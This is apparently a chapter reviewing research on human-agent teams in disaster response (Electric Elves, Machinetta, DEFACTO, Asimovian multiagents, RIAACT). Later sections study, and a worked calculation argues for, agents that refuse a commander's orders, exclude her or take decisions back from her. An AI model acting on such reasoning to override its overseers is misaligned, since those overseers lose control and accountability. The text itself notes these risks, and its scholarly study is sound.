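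The benefit of having a chief at all is clearer. The small team's score improved from 74 to 58 when the proxies asked him first, and the large team's from 73 to 42 when they asked him last. Both improvements are large compared with the spread, so they support the group's hypothesis.

Schurr and colleagues observe that adding brigades improved performance, as one would expect, but this was true only when the chief helped to direct them. When the proxies never asked him, the team with 10 brigades did almost exactly as badly as the team with 3. The automatic allocation was therefore a weak baseline, and a better algorithm might have achieved some of the same improvement without a chief.

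### Sending the decision round the team

A fixed percentage determines when a decision reaches the chief but not what happens if he is slow to make it. In 2004, Scerri and colleagues designed a new version for many uncrewed aircraft and a few people. It kept explicit roles for coordination tasks and added the transfer-of-control strategies from their earlier work on Electric Elves, so a decision no longer had to stay with a person who didn't answer.

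A *mobile agent*, a small program that moves from one computer to another, carries each decision. It contains the reasoning about whether a person could help and the strategy for transferring control. Suppose no aircraft will take the role of searching a valley. The mobile agent might go to one operator, move to a second if the first doesn't respond in time, and finally make the decision itself. Each mobile agent keeps track of its own decision, so no central program has to keep track of them all.

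The aim was to use people's expertise on the most important coordination decisions without letting slow answers delay the team. In Electric Elves, a late answer left people waiting in a meeting room. In Machinetta, the aircraft keep flying while a decision is pending, so the situation may change before the operator answers. A strategy that takes the decision back limits this delay, but several mobile agents may still reach the same operator at once.

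### Advice that covers more than one role

Schurr and colleagues drew a different lesson from the fire chief experiment. They say the chief could help less as the team grew, because each piece of his advice filled only one role. Each piece did fill only one role, but the scores don't show that he helped larger teams less. His help improved the large team's result by more than the small team's under both settings, by 21 points against 16 when the proxies asked him first, and by 31 against 1 when they asked him last. Still, a person who receives a question every few seconds can't keep up by answering them one at a time, and the researchers went on to try advice that covered more.

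In the next simulation, 30 robots looked after 80 battery-powered sensors. A full battery lasted 800 steps and a run lasted 2,500, so every sensor needed at least three recharges, for a total of at least 240 trips to the charging station, or eight per robot. A sensor whose battery ran out was lost. The human adviser could draw a rectangle on the map at any time and raise or lower the priority of every sensor inside it, whereas the fire chief had waited for a question.

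Each team member has to interpret advice given to the whole team. If a person makes one job the top priority and every robot rushes to do it, the other jobs go undone. Each robot has to consider the advice in light of its own position and current task. A robot that isn't going to help may still need to know about the new priority because its own work affects the job.

The rectangles reduced the number of separate instructions, but advisers sometimes got stuck on arbitrary local choices and did little more than point out trouble spots. Schurr and colleagues concluded that people are often no better than the agents at details but are good at choosing the team's basic approach.

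They tested this idea with the office proxies by letting a person advise the team on which role allocation method to use. They compared the teams after the teams had spent five minutes trying to find an allocation.

| Proxies | Advice | Messages | Allocation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 1,120 | No |
| 3 | Yes | 9 | Yes |
| 7 | No | 2,570 | No |
| 7 | Yes | 21 | Yes |

Without advice, the proxies in both teams sent about 370 messages each, as one would expect if they were passing the same roles around repeatedly. With advice, they sent three each. The comparison shows how much a person can reduce messaging in a team that is stuck and hasn't detected the problem, but it is little evidence of how advice would affect a team whose method already works. The larger test used seven proxies, while Schurr and colleagues had in mind offices with 100 agents and 1,000 roles.

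## Sharing control between one person and a whole team

In the fire chief experiment, asking a person improved the results of both small and large teams. The same research group then built DEFACTO, a larger system for training fire commanders, and found that a person can also make a team worse. The group later studied what agents should do when they receive an order that seems mistaken.

### A training system for fire commanders

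*The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) describes how the Los Angeles Fire Department trained its incident commanders at the time. The trainee sat at a desk facing a projected picture of a disaster and directed an assistant, who took notes. Other firefighters came off duty to act out a fixed scenario from the back of the room, talking to the trainee by radio. DEFACTO replaces these firefighters with simulated fire engines, each with its own Machinetta proxy, so that a commander can practise on larger incidents with fewer staff. In the scenario that motivated the system, a shoulder-fired missile brings down an airliner near Los Angeles International Airport and starts fires in several places at once.

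The commander can switch between a map with a list of the tasks the proxies have passed to her and a three-dimensional model in which she can go down to street level and see what a particular engine faces. The group tested both views on 20 people who knew the university campus shown in the model. They took an average of 29.3 seconds to find a certain building on the map and 17.1 seconds in the model. In a second test, they used the map to assign engines to two burning buildings, and 90% changed their assignments after seeing the same scene in three dimensions. The test didn't measure whether the new assignments were better, and some people might have changed theirs after a second look at the map alone.

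The proxies pass roles to one another as tokens, as in the group's method for very large teams. If an engine has more roles than it has resources for, it keeps the ones that make the best use of its capabilities and passes on the rest.

### Strategies for a team

In Electric Elves, a transfer-of-control strategy determined when one proxy would ask its user and when it would decide for itself. *The Future of Disaster Response* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) extends these strategies so that control can pass between a person and a whole team. In its notation, A_T is the team, A is a single agent and H is the human commander.

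| Strategy | Notation | Who assigns engines to fires |
|---|---|---|
| Team only | A_T | The proxies, throughout |
| Person only | H | The commander, from the start |
| Team first | A_T H | The proxies, but a task goes to the commander if no engine takes it |
| Engine first | AH | Each engine by itself, but it gives the commander any task it can't do immediately |

The first three are close to the settings in the fire chief experiment, where the proxies either never asked the chief, asked the chief first, or asked the chief last. In DEFACTO, every proxy can use all the strategies, and the team is supposed to use whichever suits the situation. In extreme cases, the team can exclude the commander. To choose well, it has to predict how each strategy will perform with a given person and a given number of engines.

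### A model for choosing a strategy

The single-user formula compared the quality of one decision with the harm done by waiting for it. A team has many decisions pending at once, so the new model assumes identical engines working through a list of identical tasks, with each engine completing one task per time step. Let

- n be the number of engines and m the number of tasks;
- q be the value of a decision by the team, and q_H the value of a decision by the commander;
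- n_H be the number of engines the commander can direct;
- T be the number of time steps, and t_H the step at which the commander begins to make decisions.

Each unfinished task costs one unit per step. If the team decides everything, the expected utility is

EU(team only) = Σ [n × q − (m − n × t)], for t from 1 to T.

The first term in the brackets is the value of the decisions made in that step, and the second is the number of unfinished tasks.

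The model assumes that the commander makes better decisions than the team but starts later and can't direct every engine. All m tasks go unattended until step t_H, so

EU(person only) = −m × (t_H − 1) + Σ [n_H × q_H − (m − n_H × (t − t_H))], for t from t_H to T.

The number n_H grows with team size up to a limit, B, because a person can attend to only so many engines. Engines she doesn't direct contribute nothing.

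Under the team-first strategy, the team's formula applies before step t_H and the commander's applies afterwards, with n fewer tasks left to do. The published formula subtracts n no matter how long the team has worked, so it undercounts the team's work if the commander takes over after more than one step.

This example uses invented numbers. There are 60 tasks and four time steps, and the commander starts at the second step. Each team decision is worth 5, and each of hers is worth 15. Her limit B is 10, and n_H = n × B / (n + B), which has the shape the model requires.

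| Engines | Engines she can direct | Team only | Person only | Team first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | −120 | −103 | −67 |
| 6 | 3.75 | −60 | −60 | −6 |
| 10 | 5 | 60 | 0 | 90 |
| 15 | 6 | 210 | 48 | 183 |

The commander alone does better than the team alone with four engines, equally well with six, and worse with more. The team-first strategy is the best of the three until the team is so large that handing control to the commander does more harm than good. This is the case with 15 engines, because she can direct only six of them.

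Schurr and colleagues expected this pattern for a skilled commander with a high limit. Greater skill makes the commander more valuable to a small team, and a higher limit keeps her valuable as the team grows, but the team-only strategy eventually overtakes the others. Whatever numbers are chosen, the formulas also imply that team first beats person only, since the engines do useful work while the commander is still thinking. They likewise imply that adding engines never makes any of the three strategies perform worse, as long as the commander's decisions stay equally good and she can direct at least as many engines as before.

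### When the commander made things worse

To test the strategies, the group connected DEFACTO to the RoboCup Rescue simulator. Three volunteers each directed teams of 4, 6 and 10 fire engines under the person-only, team-first and engine-first strategies. The fires started in the same places in every run, and the volunteers used only the map. Each volunteer completed three 15-minute runs for each combination of strategy and team size. These 27 runs took about nine hours, including two hours of practice. The score was the number of buildings saved. With four engines, the team by itself saved 50.

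Several results agree with the model. With four engines, strategies that involved the commander generally did better than the team by itself, and the team-first strategy did better than the person-only strategy for all three volunteers. With ten engines, the team by itself did better than every strategy involving volunteer 1 or 3. For volunteer 3, the engine-first strategy did slightly better than the team by itself when there were four engines, but worse when there were six or ten.

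When volunteers 2 and 3 used the team-first or engine-first strategy, they saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four. The fully automatic team improved with every increase in size, so Schurr and colleagues attribute the drop to human involvement. The model did not predict this drop. It allows for a commander who reaches her limit and stops adding value, but not for extra engines reducing the total.

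The obvious explanation for the drop is that the commander was overloaded. The model leaves this out because it assumes that the quality of a person's decisions doesn't depend on team size. But performance recovered with ten engines, when a commander might be expected to have even more to do. Perhaps ten engines could handle enough fires by themselves to reduce her workload. Schurr and colleagues left the question to future work. Some of the drop may also be due to chance, since each average comes from only three runs, with no published measure of spread.

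The more general finding that a person can lower a team's performance has better support, because it held for two of the three volunteers under every strategy with ten engines. Schurr and colleagues say this finding shows that the fire chief experiment's conclusion was preliminary. The two results may be compatible, because the automatic teams were very different. In the fire chief experiment, ten brigades without a chief did no better than three, so the chief had plenty to improve. DEFACTO's automatic team made good use of extra engines, and a person who interrupts a team that is already doing well has less room to improve its performance and more room to lower it.

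Schurr and colleagues suggest measuring a person's skill by having her direct four engines under the person-only strategy and comparing her result with the automatic team's. A more skilled person should then stay involved in larger teams than a less skilled one. This is a sensible start, but one test isn't enough to determine how many engines she can manage or to predict a drop like the one at six engines.

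The best strategy also depends on how DEFACTO is used. The group presented it both as a prototype for future disaster response and as a training tool. In a real fire, the number of buildings saved is a reasonable measure, and excluding the commander may save more of them. In training, a strategy that saves every building while the trainee watches teaches her little about command.

### Orders that would do harm

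If a person's orders can harm a team, the agents could stop asking for them, as in the team-only strategy, or keep accepting orders but object to the bad ones. In *Asimovian Multiagents* (2006), Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues look for rules that would let agents do the latter.

They start from the laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov published in a 1942 science fiction story. Under the first law, a robot must not injure a person or, by doing nothing, allow a person to come to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. A fire engine following these laws must therefore refuse an order if obeying would harm someone, and must otherwise obey.

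Schurr and colleagues identify three difficulties in applying these laws to mixed teams:

- Asimov wrote about one robot and one person, whereas an order to a team may help some people and harm others.
- "Harm" is too abstract for a program, so the designers have to define it in terms the program can measure.
- Neither agents nor people have perfect information, so an agent may be wrong about whether an order is harmful.

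They concentrate on the last difficulty, which is that an agent has to notice when it is too uncertain to apply the laws safely and reduce that uncertainty before it acts. They worked out the laws in two domains and needed a different approach in each. This suggests the laws are less portable than STEAM's rules, which the helicopter teams could reuse unchanged.

A simple calculation shows why uncertainty matters so much. Suppose a commander orders an engine to leave a fire and drive across the city. The engine's proxy thinks there is a probability p that the order is a mistake. If it is, staying will save three buildings. If it isn't, because the commander has seen a larger fire, staying will lose six. Compared with obeying, refusal has an expected value of

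3p − 6(1 − p),

so the engine should refuse only if p is more than two thirds. It could also ask her to confirm the order. If her answer is always right, asking has an expected value of 3p − c, where c is the harm done by the delay. When p is one half, refusing loses 1.5 buildings on average and asking gains 1.5 − c. Asking is therefore the best choice as long as the delay does less damage than losing one and a half buildings, and in a spreading fire this depends on how quickly she answers.

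### Settling a disagreement before the deadline

*RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008), short for "Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time", addresses this problem of timing. Earlier planning methods, including the one in Electric Elves, assumed that the person's decision was right. *RIAACT* drops this assumption and lets either side disagree with the other.

Either the team or the commander starts with a decision and can make it or transfer it to the other side. Once one side has decided, the other agrees or disagrees. The team counts as agreeing with the commander if it lacks the information to object. If they disagree, the team can carry out the decision anyway or try to resolve the disagreement first. There is a reward only if everything is finished before a deadline.

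The model is a Markov decision process in which actions take uncertain amounts of time. RIAACT has only seven general states. For each state, it calculates a curve that gives the value of each action for any amount of time remaining, rather than dividing time into small steps as Electric Elves does. The team uses the curves to choose the best action.

In the published example, a team decision takes half a second on average and a human decision takes three seconds. When there is plenty of time, the team gives the decision to the commander. If she hasn't decided when 3.6 seconds remain, the best action is to transfer the decision back to the team, which will make a worse decision but make it in time.

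The same reasoning determines whether a disagreement is worth resolving. In the example, a team decision is worth six buildings if the commander agrees with it and five if she doesn't. An attempt to resolve the disagreement could gain one building, but if it overruns the deadline, the team gets nothing. The attempt is worthwhile only if

(chance of finishing in time) × 6 > 5,

which requires a chance of more than 83%. Resolving a disagreement takes nine seconds on average in this example, with a standard deviation of five, so the chance reaches 83% when about 14 seconds remain. The calculated policy requires 14.8 seconds, since the team also needs time to carry out the decision.

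The corresponding values for the commander's decisions appear to contain a mistake. The paper gives 7.5 buildings for a decision the team disagrees with and six for one it accepts. If these values were right, resolving a disagreement would lower the reward, and the team would never try to do it. But the paper reports that the team also gains by resolving disagreements over the commander's decisions, so the second value should presumably be higher than 7.5.

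RIAACT coordinates the agents through joint commitments, as STEAM does. If one engine's proxy detects a disagreement, the whole team commits to resolving it, so six engines don't raise the same objection separately. Joint commitments also let RIAACT avoid planning for each agent's private observations, which would make the calculation far too large.

### The test with a simulated commander

The group tested RIAACT in DEFACTO with six engines and a simulated commander. Simulating the commander allowed them to repeat the test many times. Each test began with the team disagreeing with a decision by the commander and 8.7 seconds left before the fires spread out of control. One team always accepted the decision, another always rejected it, and a third followed RIAACT's policy. The researchers assumed that half of the team's objections were useful, and they varied the average time needed to resolve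 a disagreement from three to twelve seconds.

Averaged over 50 runs, RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed policy. Its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve, but it remained statistically significant (p = 0.0163) in the condition where Schurr and colleagues say the difference may be smallest. This is puzzling because the best policy in that condition should be to carry out the commander's decision at once, as the accepting team does. Resolving a disagreement there takes 12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of two seconds, so an attempt has only about a 5% chance of finishing within 8.7 seconds.

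The clearer advantage in the faster conditions supports the idea that a team should discuss a doubtful order when there is time. But the researchers set both the accuracy of the objections and the value of a resolved disagreement. RIAACT doesn't specify how a commander and her engines would settle a disagreement. It assumes that a successful discussion leads to a better decision, but in a real discussion the side that is wrong may persuade the other.

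### Who should have the last word?

The case for letting agents refuse orders rests on the commander's limited view. Schurr and colleagues point out that she may understand the incident as a whole, but no one can give her accurate, timely information about what each engine faces. An engine's proxy may have information that its street is blocked or its tank is empty. If it obeys anyway, it wastes time that the team can't recover. DEFACTO's results also show that even people trying their best can do worse than the automatic team.

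But the proxy's view is limited too. Schurr and colleagues describe agents that observe only their own surroundings and learn everything else from messages. An order may look harmful to an engine because the engine hasn't received the information behind it. The engine is probably right if it objects because of the state of its own tank, but the commander is in a better position to judge which part of the city should have priority.

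None of these experiments shows that agents can tell good orders from bad ones. The DEFACTO volunteers sometimes lowered the score over a whole run, but this doesn't show which of their orders were harmful, or whether a proxy could have recognised them at the time. In the RIAACT test, the objections were useful half the time because the researchers set the probability at 0.5. A team could follow real objections if they were nearly always right, but would do better to obey the orders if the objections were rarely right.

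Schurr and colleagues accept that, for moral or political reasons, people must be allowed to make some decisions regardless of who would make them better. If an engine refuses to go to a building and someone dies there, the commander may have to answer for a death she tried to prevent. An engine that states its objection and then follows her final decision leaves her in charge, but it will carry out some bad orders. RIAACT comes close to this when it carries out a disputed order for lack of time. But it also takes a decision back from a commander who is slow to make it, and she may have to answer for that decision too.

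People can also stay in charge by asking agents for plans instead of waiting for agents to object. In later work on disaster response, Ramchurn, Jiang and colleagues found that people who could request plans from an agent completed more tasks, and worked more efficiently, than people who divided up the work among themselves. They warn that this flexibility could lead to poor performance if unchecked. The comparison group worked without an agent, so the study doesn't show whether the agent would have done better without the people.
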